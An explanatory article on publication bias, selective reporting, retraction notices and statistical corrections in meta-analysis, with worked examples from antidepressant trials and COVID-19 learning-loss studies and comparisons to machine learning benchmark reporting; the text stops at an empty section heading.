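# Publication Bias and Retractions in Machine Learning and AI Evaluation Research

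## What are publication bias and retraction, and how does a meta-analysis work?

Publication bias is the distortion that arises when a study's result affects whether it gets published. If the trials in which a drug worked get published but the trials in which it failed do not, a doctor who reads every published trial will overestimate how well the drug works. A retraction is a formal notice, usually from the publisher, that readers should not rely on a published work. Medicine and psychology have spent decades developing methods for both problems. Machine learning, the field that builds programs that learn from data, also relies on published claims that one thing works better than another, but it publishes them very differently.

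A research literature can mislead because researchers left studies unpublished, measured something badly, or made up data. These problems need different remedies. For example, tracking down missing studies or statistically correcting for them does not fix bad measurements or remove fabricated data.

### Pooling three studies

A meta-analysis is a statistical combination of the results of several studies of one question. It needs two numbers from each study.

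An effect size is the measured difference between two conditions, expressed on a scale that lets researchers compare studies. Two antidepressant trials may use different questionnaires, one scored out of 52 and the other out of 60, so a gap of three points does not mean the same thing in both. Researchers usually divide the gap between the group averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual patients' scores. A three-point gap with a standard deviation of ten points gives an effect size of 0.3. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

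The other number is the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study on a new sample. Quadrupling the number of patients halves it. Papers often omit the standard error, but Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, show how to recover it. A 95% confidence interval for a difference is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so dividing the width by 3.92 gives the standard error. It can also be calculated from an exact P value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect). For example, a difference of 0.03 with P = 0.008 lies 2.652 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.03 / 2.652, or 0.011.

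Most methods of meta-analysis are versions of a weighted average, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain in the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health research. The commonest weight is one divided by the square of the standard error, hence the name "inverse-variance". Here are three invented trials of one drug:

| Trial | Patients (roughly) | Effect size | Standard error | Weight | Effect × weight |
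|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 25 | 10 |
| C | 25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 6.25 | 5 |
| Sum | | | | 131.25 | 35 |

The pooled effect is 35 / 131.25, or 0.27. Its standard error is one over the square root of the summed weights, or 0.087, which gives a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.44. A plain average of the three effects would be 0.47, because it gives the 25-patient study the same weight as the 400-patient study.

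This calculation is a fixed-effect analysis, which treats all three trials as estimates of one true effect. That is often implausible, since patients and doses differ from trial to trial. Real differences in effect between studies, beyond sampling error, are called heterogeneity. A random-effects analysis allows for them by assuming that each trial has its own true effect, drawn from some distribution. It adds the estimated variance of that distribution to each squared standard error before computing the weights. For the three trials above, the oldest and simplest estimator (DerSimonian and Laird's) gives a variance of 0.013. The weights fall to 42.9, 18.8 and 5.8, the pooled effect rises to 0.31, and the interval widens to run from 0.07 to 0.55. The effect rises because trial C's share of the total weight has nearly doubled. Deeks and colleagues warn that if small studies overstate the effect,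 for instance because of publication bias, a random-effects analysis makes the overstatement worse. They also warn that three studies are far too few to estimate heterogeneity well.

All three invented effects are exactly twice their standard errors, so each just passes the conventional threshold for statistical significance (P below 0.05). If journals published only significant results, a trial of C's size would be published only if it measured an effect of about 0.78 or more, while a trial of A's size would need only 0.20. Now suppose the sponsor never published a fourth trial, as large as B, in which the drug had no effect. Including it would lower the fixed-effect estimate from 0.27 to 0.22. The pooling formula doesn't account for unpublished trials, but statisticians have devised tests for signs that some are missing.

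### A case in which the missing trials could be counted

Usually nobody knows how many studies went unpublished. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *In the Literature* (2009) recounts the worst case he imagined, in which journals hold the 5% of studies that found an effect by luck and file drawers hold the other 95%.

Nearly thirty years later, Rosenthal was on a team that got to examine unpublished results. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it plans to use in its application, fix the methods in advance, and hand over the raw data afterwards. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) took the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients,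 and searched for the matching journal articles. When they couldn't find a match in the databases, they wrote to the manufacturers.

The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive (51%), and companies or investigators had published 37 of those. The other 36 trials were negative or questionable. Of these, 22 went unpublished, 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive result, and 3 appeared in articles that agreed with the FDA's judgment. The journals therefore contained 51 of the trials, 48 of them presented as positive (94%). The pooled effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. For individual drugs, the effect size in the journals was 11% to 69% higher.

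The paper's figures also let us roughly divide that inflation into two parts. In the FDA's data, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raises the average from 0.31 to 0.37. The rest of the increase, from 0.37 to 0.41, comes from how the articles reported the published trials.

Turner and colleagues left out articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted a few trials as unpublished that had appeared in such articles. They could not tell whether authors had failed to submit papers or editors had rejected them. All 12 drugs still beat placebo in the full data, though by less than in the published articles. The missing trials were about as large as the published ones (a median of 146 patients against 153), which makes them hard to detect from the published trials alone. *Impact of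 Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* used funnel plots, which set each published trial's effect against its precision, and found nothing amiss for any of the drugs.

Reporting has improved since. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants and 30 trials. All 15 positive trials were published as positive, and 7 of the 15 others were published as not positive, a much higher share than before. The inflation in effect size was 0.05 instead of 0.10, and it disappeared when the team counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. Between the two groups of drugs, journal editors had begun to require researchers to register a trial before it starts, and in 2007 Congress made registration a legal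 requirement. The team thinks these rules played a major role, but allows that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of the improvement without them.

### Publication bias, selective reporting and p-hacking

The antidepressant record is distorted in more than one way. The 22 missing trials are publication bias in the strict sense, since entire studies went unpublished in large part because of their results.

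The 11 trials published as positive are an example of selective reporting, which means running several analyses, models or tests and reporting only the favourable ones. In each trial, the drug had failed on the protocol's primary outcome. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and two placed it below a more favourable one. Readers could discover this by checking the protocols, but not by searching for unpublished studies, because these trials were already in print.

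P-hacking is a narrower practice in which an analyst tries different ways of handling the same data (dropping outliers, adding a control variable, stopping early) until the P value falls below 0.05. If a treatment does nothing, five independent tests still have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result, and twenty have a 64% chance. P-hacking is difficult to prove from outside because the analyst may have had an honest reason to switch methods. The 2022 update by Turner and colleagues describes two negative trials of the drug desvenlafaxine that were published only as a single pooled analysis. The article used a method other than the primary one to handle patients who dropped out, and the pooled result was significant. With the primary method, the pooled effect was 0.10 and far from significant (P = 0.27). The published record is not enough to determine whether anyone searched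 for a method that would produce a significant result.

### Retraction, correction, expression of concern, withdrawal

An editor who learns of a problem in a published paper can choose from several notices. A correction deals with an error that does not invalidate the conclusions. *Corrections and Version Control*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, restricts corrections to errors of fact that the authors should have recognised at the time. A method that has since gone out of favour does not qualify, and debate about it belongs in a letter or a new paper.

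Retraction is meant for findings that readers cannot rely on, but a paper can be retracted for reasons other than wrong results. Many journals follow the criteria of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance* lists the current criteria, which include fabrication, plagiarism, duplicate publication, compromised peer review and authorship that nobody can verify. A plagiarised paper can therefore be retracted even if its results are accurate. The criteria also cover any meta-analysis whose conclusions depend on work that a journal has since corrected or retracted.

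Publishers sometimes retract hundreds or thousands of papers at once, usually because of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent articles. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, these batches can include papers by authors who had no part in the fraud, and COPE now recommends that editors offer those authors a new review before retracting their work. A meta-analyst therefore can't infer much from a retraction alone about whether a particular number is wrong, or why.

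An expression of concern is a warning that an editor issues when doubts about a paper are credible but the evidence is not yet sufficient for a decision. COPE recommends one when an investigation will take several months. The expression of concern may be followed by a correction, a retraction or no change, and sometimes it stays in place because nobody can resolve the matter.

"Withdrawal" has the least settled meaning of these terms. The US National Library of Medicine indexes a journal notice with that label as a retraction, according to the Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature*. But authors can also withdraw their own work, without any ruling by an editor, from a preprint server or from a conference that is still reviewing it. They may do so because they found a fatal error, or only because the reviews were discouraging.

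### How machine learning publishes

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which have fixed deadlines and take a few months to review papers. Most authors also post a preprint, a public version that doesn't need reviewers' approval, and other researchers start building on it straight away. Companies announce many of their largest models in their own reports, which may never go through peer review.

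A typical paper proposes a new method and compares it with existing methods, called baselines, on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. The central claim is often one row of a table with the highest score in bold. Some benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public ranking that stays open to new entries.

Chance affects these scores too. Training usually starts from random values and takes the data in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. With another seed, the same method gets a somewhat different score. If a new method averages 82.0% over three seeds and the baseline 81.0%, and each method's scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the standard error of the one-point gain is about 0.65. The gain is then roughly one and a half standard errors, which is short of the usual threshold. The choice of test questions adds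 more error. For a score of 82% on 1,000 questions, that choice alone gives a standard error of about 1.2 points, though the error in the gap is usually smaller when both methods answer the same questions. If researchers ran each method once and reported only the two scores, a meta-analyst can calculate an effect size but can't work out how much of it is due to the seed.

Some of a clinical trial report carries over to such a paper easily enough. The baseline does the job of the placebo group, and the gap in scores is the effect. Even the reporting checklists that some medical journals require, which ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2026) mention, have a relative in the checklist that NeurIPS asks authors to complete. Other parts normally have no counterpart:

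- A registration number, which leads to a protocol that the researchers filed before the first patient enrolled.
- A primary outcome. Machine learning authors are generally free to decide which benchmarks to feature after they have seen the scores.
- A sample size that the researchers justified in advance. The number of seeds tends to depend on what the authors can afford.
- An account of every participant, including those who dropped out. Few papers count the training runs that failed or the settings that the authors tried and discarded.
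- A regulator with the complete list of trials and the raw data, which is what made the antidepressant comparison possible.

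## How can published studies reveal that others are missing?

Without a regulator's list, a meta-analyst has only the published studies, but these can still show signs that others are missing. If journals publish only significant results, a small study has to overstate the effect by more than a large one to be published, so published effects grow as precision falls. The distribution of P values also drops sharply at 0.05. Most of the methods below rely on one of these patterns, and they give wrong results when the pattern has another cause.

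### A literature in which the truth is known

Suppose a treatment has a true effect size of 0.10, and research teams test it in trials with 20, 50, 100 or 400 people in each of two arms. The standard error (SE) of the measured effect is close to √(2/n), where n is the number of people per arm. The z value is the measured effect divided by its SE. In this example, journals publish a trial only if z exceeds 1.96, meaning that the result favours the treatment with P below 0.05.

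Before selection, the measured effects follow a normal curve around 0.10. The journals cut off everything below 1.96 standard errors, and the average of what remains is

mean published effect = 0.10 + SE × φ(a) / [1 − Φ(a)], with a = 1.96 − 0.10/SE

where φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a and Φ(a) is the area to the left of a. With 50 people per arm, SE is 0.20 and a is 1.46. The height there is 0.137 and the area to the right is 0.072, so the mean published effect is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.137/0.072, or 0.48.

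| People per arm | Standard error | Smallest publishable effect | Chance of publication | Mean published effect | Mean published z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.316 | 0.62 | 5.0% | 0.75 | 2.38 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.39 | 7.2% | 0.48 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.28 | 10.5% | 0.34 | 2.44 |
| 400 | 0.071 | 0.14 | 29.3% | 0.18 | 2.59 |

If one trial of each size is published and reports exactly the mean for its size, the inverse-variance weights are 10, 25, 50 and 200. The fixed-effect estimate is then 73.4/285, or 0.26, with a standard error of 0.06. This estimate is highly significant and more than two and a half times the true effect. At these rates, the teams would have to run about 47 trials to get one of each size published, leaving about 43 unpublished.

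### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

A funnel plot shows each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. If no studies are missing and the true effect does not depend on study size, the points scatter symmetrically and spread out towards the bottom, like an upside-down funnel. In the example, the lower left is empty, and the points drift to the right as the trials get smaller.

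Matthias Egger and colleagues turned this picture into a test in 1997. They fitted a straight line to the z values:

z = a + b × (1/SE)

If small and large studies measure the same effect, z equals that effect divided by SE, and the line passes through the origin. An intercept (a) far from zero indicates asymmetry. The four example trials give a = 2.31 and b = 0.02. Their z values barely rise from the smallest trial to the largest, whereas a real effect of 0.26 would raise z from about 0.8 to 3.7.

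The test has little power when there are few studies. It compares the intercept with its standard error using a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of studies minus two. With ten studies, the intercept must exceed 2.3 standard errors to count as significant. With four, it must exceed 4.3, and the standard error is also large. Cochrane therefore advises against testing for asymmetry with fewer than about ten studies. The test also needs studies of varied size. Both the test and the plot are unlikely to reveal missing trials that were as large as the published ones, such as the 23 unpublished antidepressant trials.

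A significant asymmetry test doesn't prove publication bias either. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, which covers attempts to change health behaviour by telling people what others do, found clear asymmetry with Egger's test (z = 3.57). But it warned that such tests are often underpowered and can't conclusively identify publication bias, and it also fitted models that adjust for the bias.

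### Trim-and-fill and the fail-safe N

Trim-and-fill, which Sue Duval and Richard Tweedie introduced in 2000, tries to estimate and fill in the missing studies. It assumes that these are the studies with the least favourable effects, and that the complete funnel plot would be symmetrical. It uses ranks to estimate how many studies on the right have no counterpart on the left. It sets those studies aside, recalculates the centre from the rest, and repeats until the number stops changing. Then it restores the studies it set aside and adds a mirror image of each.

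For the example trials, trim-and-fill sets aside the two smallest and puts the centre at 0.22. It then adds two imaginary trials, with effects of −0.32 and −0.05, and the final estimate is still 0.22. About 43 trials are missing, however, and the method removes only a quarter of the exaggeration. Its assumption about which trials are missing is wrong here because the journals selected on significance. A trial with 400 people per arm and an effect of 0.13 stayed unpublished, while one with 20 per arm and an effect of 0.65 was published.

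Rosenthal's fail-safe N, which he proposed in his 1979 paper on the file drawer, gives no corrected effect. It is the number of unpublished studies, averaging z = 0, that would make the combined result non-significant:

N = (sum of the z values)² / 2.71 − k

where k is the number of published studies and 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the one-sided 5% threshold. The example z values sum to 9.81, so N is 96.2/2.71 − 4, or about 32. Rosenthal suggested treating a result as robust if N exceeded 5k + 10, which is 30 here. The example passes, with an estimate 2.6 times too large.

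The assumption that unpublished studies average z = 0 also makes the fail-safe N too large. When a treatment has no effect and journals publish only the significant positive results, the unpublished studies average slightly below zero. Suppose 40 published trials all tested such a treatment. One trial in 40 passes the threshold by chance, so another 1,560 are unpublished, and the 1,600 trials together average z = 0. The fail-safe N for the 40 published trials is about 3,190, twice the number of unpublished trials needed to cancel them.

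### PET and PEESE

If small studies exaggerate more than large ones, a regression can estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. The precision-effect test (PET) fits

effect = b₀ + b₁ × SE

with weights of 1/SE². This is Egger's line multiplied through by SE, so Egger's slope is now the intercept, b₀, which is the estimated effect at a standard error of zero. For the example it is 0.02.

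PET works best when there is no true effect. The formula above then makes the mean published effect exactly 2.34 × SE, a straight line through zero, so PET would return zero, while ordinary pooling of four such trials would give 0.24. When there is a real effect, very large trials nearly always reach significance, so selection barely affects them and the curve of published means flattens out near SE = 0. A straight line fitted to that curve underestimates the true effect.

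PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard errors) accounts for the flattening by replacing SE with SE². Analysts usually run PET first and report its estimate unless it differs significantly from zero, in which case they report the PEESE estimate. For the example trials, PET gives 0.02 and PEESE gives 0.16, while the true effect is 0.10. The results of four real trials would scatter around their averages, so a PET estimate of 0.02 would seldom be significant, and most analysts would conclude that the treatment probably does nothing.

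Both regressions extrapolate beyond the most precise study, which gives one or two very large studies great influence over the answer.

### Selection models

A selection model describes the publication rule directly. It starts from the random-effects distribution of what studies would find, with mean μ and between-study variance τ², and multiplies it by a weight w(p), the relative chance that a result with P value p gets into print. The probability density of a published effect is then

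f(effect) = w(p) × Normal(effect; μ, SE² + τ²) / A

where A is the average weight over all the results that a study of that precision could have produced. A computer searches for the values of μ, τ and the weights that make the published effects most probable. Larry Hedges and Jack Vevea developed versions in the 1990s in which w is a staircase, constant within ranges of P values and free to jump at thresholds such as 0.05. The simplest version, the three-parameter selection model (3PSM), has a single step. Significant results get a weight of 1, and the model estimates one weight for the rest.

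Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, illustrate the correction with an example. If favourable significant results were five times as likely to be published as the others, non-significant studies would be published at only a fifth of the rate, so counting each published one five times would restore the original proportions.

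If there is no heterogeneity and journals follow the rule from the example, a selection model recovers the true effect of 0.10 exactly. This success is partly circular, because the model contains the same rule that generated the data. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) similarly note in *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis* that simulations in which journals follow the model's rule give an upper bound on its performance. In practice, editors might also favour large effects, or be more willing to publish a result with P = 0.051 than one with P = 0.60. The estimated weight for non-significant studies is also very uncertain when only a few of them have been published.

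Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy worked out in 2019 when data can identify the publication rule. One approach uses replications, which show what the original studies would look like without selection. The other uses only a meta-analysis and assumes that true effects are unrelated to standard errors. Without selection, the results of imprecise studies should then look like those of precise studies with extra noise. A gap among the non-significant results shows how strongly journals select. Once the rule is known, researchers can correct even a single study's estimate. If a trial with 50 people per arm reports 0.48 under the example's rule, the corrected estimate is about 0.22, the true effect at which half of all published trials that size would report more than 0.48.

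Outside clinical trials, analysts can also assume that only results past some cut-off get reported, for instance by fitting a truncated regression of classifier accuracy on sample size.

### P-curve and z-curve

Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons designed p-curve (2014) to use only significant results, so it doesn't depend on how many non-significant ones are missing. If there is no effect, all P values below 0.05 are equally likely, so a fifth of significant results should have P below 0.01. If there is a real effect, more of the P values are close to zero. P-hacking tends to produce a cluster just under 0.05, because analysts stop once they get a significant result.

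The formal p-curve test divides each significant P value by 0.05 and tests whether the results are smaller than expected if there were no effect. The example trials give 0.35, 0.32, 0.30 and 0.19, which combine to a P value of 0.13. This is not convincing evidence of an effect, even though the effect exists, because the trials have too little statistical power. Among published trials with 20 people per arm, 24% would have P below 0.01, barely more than the 20% expected if there were no effect. With 400 people per arm, 42% would.

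Z-curve also uses the significant results, but it estimates power, the chance that a study of a given design reaches significance. It fits a mixture of normal curves, each cut off at 1.96, to the significant z values and infers the power that would produce them. *How Can I Study from Below, that which Is Above?* (Sotola, 2023) describes the output as the percentage of a set of studies that would replicate. In the example, the four published trials have an average power of 13%, and about 9% of all the trials the teams ran reached significance. Results have plainly been heavily selected if every published one is significant but only 9% of attempts reach significance. Four trials are too few for z-curve to estimate either percentage.

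Heterogeneity changes what both methods measure. Suppose the true effect is zero in half of all trials with 50 people per arm and 0.40 in the other half, for an average of 0.20. About 2.5% of the first half and 52% of the second would find a statistically significant benefit. If only those trials were published, 95% of published trials would come from the half where the treatment works, and the average true effect across the published trials would be 0.38. P-curve is designed to estimate that 0.38, so it can't be used to infer the treatment's average effect across all the trials.

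### Averaging over the models

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) fits many models and weights each one according to the data. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* describes the full version, which has 36 models. They combine two options for the effect (present or absent), two for heterogeneity, and nine for publication bias: no bias, PET, PEESE, and six selection models with different steps.

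Each model starts with a prior probability. By default, models with an effect share half the total and models without one share the other half. The analysis multiplies each prior by how well that model predicted the published effects, then rescales the results to sum to one. The final estimate is the average of the models' estimates, weighted by these posterior probabilities. For example, if a selection model estimating 0.10 had a posterior probability of 0.8 and a no-bias model estimating 0.26 had the other 0.2, the average would be 0.13. The Bayes factor for an effect is the posterior odds of an effect divided by the prior odds. A Bayes factor of 1 favors neither side, and by convention one above 10 is strong evidence for an effect.

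RoBMA's results still depend on which models it averages. Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed nine experiments in which the psychologist Daryl Bem claimed that people can sense future events. An earlier version of RoBMA, whose two selection models assumed that journals favour significant results in either direction, gave a Bayes factor of 98 for precognition. The team then added four models of a more plausible kind of selection, in which journals favour results in the predicted direction. The Bayes factor fell to 1.9, and the estimated effect fell from 0.149 to 0.097.

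One-sided selection models also require all effects to be coded in the same direction. Before running RoBMA on 175 outcomes from nutrition research, Hester (2026), in *Quantifying Evidential Rigor in Meta-Analytic Corpora*, flipped signs where necessary so that a positive number always meant a benefit. Without that step, a model might treat beneficial results as the failures that tend to go unpublished.

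### Small-study effects with nothing missing

A small-study effect can appear even when every study has been published. Small trials may offer weekly therapy to severely ill patients while large ones send everyone a leaflet, and the therapy may really work better. Researchers who expect a big effect may plan a smaller trial, because detecting it takes fewer people. Small studies may also be less rigorous, and their effects may be exaggerated if, for example, assessors know who received the treatment. Event rates near zero can cause asymmetry too.

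A funnel plot is sometimes asymmetric because effect sizes and their standard errors are mathematically linked. Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026), in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, point out that a standardised effect and its standard error both depend on the same standard deviation. If a study measures too little spread among its pupils, both numbers will be too large. The effect size also enters the formula for its own standard error, which for two arms of n people each is more exactly √(2/n + d²/4n), where d is the effect. With 20 people per arm, the standard error rises from 0.316 at an effect of 0.10 to 0.329 at 0.80. These links are often slight, but they can be enough to tilt the funnel in a large meta-analysis.

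Heterogeneity also makes regression methods less reliable. If true effects vary a lot, even very large studies will have different results, but weighting by 1/SE² treats each result as nearly exact. The regression line then depends heavily on which settings the largest studies happened to come from.

Dependent effects cause a related problem. One study may report twenty effect sizes from several tests given to the same children. If an analyst treats these as twenty independent studies, the standard errors come out too small, and one small study with an odd result can fill a corner of the funnel. Analysts can cluster the standard errors by study or use a single average per study. But *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a meta-analysis of whether good deeds make people readier to misbehave, reports that no method was known to correct for publication bias in a model with several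 effects per study. It therefore used RoBMA, even though RoBMA ignores the dependence.

None of these methods identifies fabricated studies, which can have any effect size and standard error that the fabricator likes.

### How accurate are the corrections?

Evan Carter, Felix Schönbrodt, Will Gervais and Joseph Hilgard ran the best-known comparison of meta-analytic methods in 2019, including ordinary random-effects analysis, trim-and-fill, PET, PEESE and selection models. They simulated meta-analyses of 10, 30, 60 or 100 studies with true effects of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and three levels each of heterogeneity, publication bias and questionable research practices such as p-hacking, for a total of 432 combinations. No method consistently beat the others, and LMU's *Meta-Showdown Explorer* lets readers look up how each one did in each combination.

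A method's accuracy depends on the amount of bias and heterogeneity, which the analyst doesn't know. Carter and his colleagues recommended reporting results from several methods and considering which conditions are plausible. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) objects that the results often contradict each other and leave readers with no clear conclusion. Bartoš and colleagues worry that researchers will favour whichever method supports what they already believe, and propose model averaging instead. Averaging removes the temptation to choose an estimate afterwards, but the result still depends on the models and priors used.

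People who invent methods face the same temptation, because they can choose simulations that favor their own methods. Z-curve's developer, who runs the Replication Index blog, tried to avoid this in the blog's *Carter et al. (2019)* (2025) by testing z-curve on the exact simulations that Carter's team had used.

Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, compared meta-analyses with multi-laboratory replications, because simulations can't show how real journals and researchers behave. In these replications, many labs run the same experiment under a plan they registered in advance, and they report the result whatever it is. Among 15 psychological effects that had both, the two estimates differed significantly for 12, and the meta-analytic effects were on average almost three times as large as the replication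 effects. Three correction methods, trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE and 3PSM, did not substantively improve the agreement.

Kvarven and colleagues concluded that the corrections don't work well enough. Lewis and colleagues replied that this conclusion assumes, without showing, that bias caused the gap between the meta-analyses and the replications. They reanalysed the 13 meta-analyses that had larger estimates than the replications and at least one non-significant or unfavourable study. For each, they calculated a worst-case estimate by excluding every significant favourable result. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in 62% of the meta-analyses the worst-case estimate was still larger than the replication's. If journals select only on significance, publication bias alone can't explain those gaps.

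Differences in materials might also explain why a meta-analysis and a multi-laboratory replication find effects of different sizes. The studies in a meta-analysis use varied materials, which researchers often fit to their own participants, while multi-laboratory projects usually standardise them. Lewis and colleagues cite an experiment on whether imagining contact with a member of an outgroup makes people friendlier to that group. The original used British Muslims as the outgroup for non-Muslim British students. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites in nine countries used Muslims, although prejudice towards them probably varied between countries. Lewis and a colleague also replicated an experiment on how people learn categories and got an effect of 0.17, against 1.49 in the original. After four more attempts that removed small differences in method, the effect was 0.71.

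This evidence makes heterogeneity a serious candidate explanation, but the worst-case analysis is less decisive than it looks because it assumes that the published non-significant studies are representative of all non-significant studies. Researchers may be more willing to write up a result with P = 0.07 in the predicted direction than an effect of zero, in which case even the worst case is too optimistic. In both teams' data, larger meta-analytic effects went with larger replication effects. The correlation was 0.72, but with only 15 pairs, its 95% interval was wide (0.32 to 0.90). The meta-analyses therefore carried some information about which effects were big, even though they overestimated the sizes.

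Corrections also tend to be small. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* describes an analysis by Sladekova, Webb and Field of 433 meta-analyses, in which the most aggressive method, PET, lowered effects by an average of 0.032 on the scale of a correlation. In meta-analyses with few studies, the correction often increased the effect, which publication bias in favour of larger effects would not explain. A small average correction could mean that there is little bias or that the methods miss most of it, but the replication results make it hard to assume that there is little bias.

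### Learning losses during the COVID-19 pandemic

Luskova and colleagues applied many of these methods to an influential meta-analysis of how much pupils fell behind when schools closed. It contains 291 estimates from 42 studies in 15 countries. The original analysis put the average loss at 0.14 standard deviations. Pupils normally gain about 0.40 in a school year, so this is roughly 35% of a year's learning. These are the main results, with losses as positive numbers:

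| Method | Estimated loss | Share of a school year |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, clustered by study | 0.140 | 35% |
| No correction, ordinary random effects | 0.124 | 31% |
| PET | 0.271 | 68% |
| PEESE | 0.245 | 61% |
| 3PSM | 0.123 | 31% |
| RoBMA | 0.118 | 30% |
| MAIVE | 0.119 | 30% |
| RTMA | 0.039 | 10% |
| Only estimates that were not significant losses | −0.021 (a gain) | −5% |

Two of the methods, MAIVE (meta-analysis instrumental variable estimation) and RTMA (right-truncated meta-analysis), are more recent. MAIVE replaces each squared standard error with a prediction from the sample size, then runs a version of PET-PEESE on the predictions. Researchers can lower a standard error by changing their analysis, but they can't easily change the sample size. The substitution also weakens the arithmetical link between effects and standard errors. RTMA allows for p-hacking by fitting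 its model only to results that were not statistically significant losses.

The PET and PEESE corrections nearly double the estimated loss. If journals and agencies had favoured large, significant losses, the less precise studies should show larger losses, and the corrections should shrink the estimate. Instead, the most precise data sets tended to show larger losses. The median sample was 50,000 pupils, and the largest was almost 11 million. Because a few very large data sets carry so much weight and heterogeneity is extreme, the regressions probably reflect where those data came from more than publication bias. Luskova and colleagues also advise caution about the regressions because effects and standard errors are linked.

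Methods based on P values also had trouble with these samples. In a study of millions of pupils, even a modest loss is overwhelmingly significant, so nearly all the P values were close to zero and p-curve was uninformative. A caliper test, which compares the number of results just above and just below the significance threshold, found no robust sign of p-hacking.

The team puts most trust in RoBMA and MAIVE, which rest on different assumptions and both give a loss of about 0.12. Most of the change from 0.14, which the team reads as a modest correction for bias, comes from the weighting, and the two methods corrected almost nothing. An ordinary random-effects model, which like RoBMA ignores the clustering of estimates within studies, gave 0.124 before any correction, only 0.006 more than RoBMA. The team ran MAIVE without inverse-variance weights, and a plain average of all 291 estimates gave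 0.126, only 0.007 more than MAIVE.

RTMA's much lower estimate is harder to dismiss entirely. The team discounts it because the model fits part of the data poorly, and it is based on only 41 estimates. Those 41 estimates average a slight gain. This average is a deliberate worst case that assumes infinitely strong selection.

The average loss would fall to zero only if significant losses were almost 30 times as likely to be published as other results. That seems implausible for a literature built largely on administrative records, though nobody has a list of the analyses that went unreported. Publication bias could more easily have exaggerated the loss than created it. If significant losses were four times as likely to be published as other results, the estimate would be 0.068, about half the original.

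The team then also assumed that design flaws had skewed the significant studies by an average of 0.05 and the others by 0.01. This raised the estimated loss to 0.097, which the team took as support for its preferred figure of 0.12. But such a correction raises the estimate only if the flawed studies understated the loss. If they had exaggerated it by the same amounts, which is the usual worry, the estimate would have fallen to about 0.04, or a tenth of a school year.

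## What should a meta-analysis do with retracted or fabricated studies?

A meta-analyst should check whether any included study has been retracted, leave out the studies that can't be trusted, and report the pooled estimate both with and without them. Journals can take years to retract a fabricated trial and may never do so, so the analyst should also judge the studies that haven't been retracted, which takes much longer than looking up retractions.

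### Why publication-bias tests miss an invented study

Suppose five genuine studies each find an effect of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.20. Their pooled estimate is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.09, which is not significantly different from zero. A sixth, fabricated study reports an effect of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.10. Each genuine study gets a weight of 25 and the fabricated one gets 100, so the fixed-effect estimate rises to (5 × 25 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.80) / 225, or 0.41, with a standard error of 0.07. The fabricated study gets 44% of the weight because its small standard error makes it look the most reliable.

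The usual corrections don't help:

| Method | Estimate from all six studies |
|---|---|
| Fixed effect | 0.41 |
| Random effects | 0.24 |
| Trim-and-fill, looking for missing unfavourable studies | 0.41 |
| PEESE | 1.03 |
| PET | 1.50 |

In this example, the fabricated study is the most precise and has the largest effect. Publication bias produces the opposite pattern, so Egger's intercept is −7 instead of positive. PET and PEESE extrapolate beyond the fabricated study and make the error much larger. A selection model would not find that non-significant results are missing, because all five genuine studies were published with non-significant results.

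A heterogeneity test would flag the invented study because 0.80 is so far from the other results, but it can't distinguish a fake study from a real one that used a better treatment. A fabricator could also avoid the flag by inventing a smaller effect. If the invented effect were 0.30, the pooled estimate would be 0.19 with P = 0.005, and the six results would differ by less than expected from sampling error alone.

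### How investigators find fabrication

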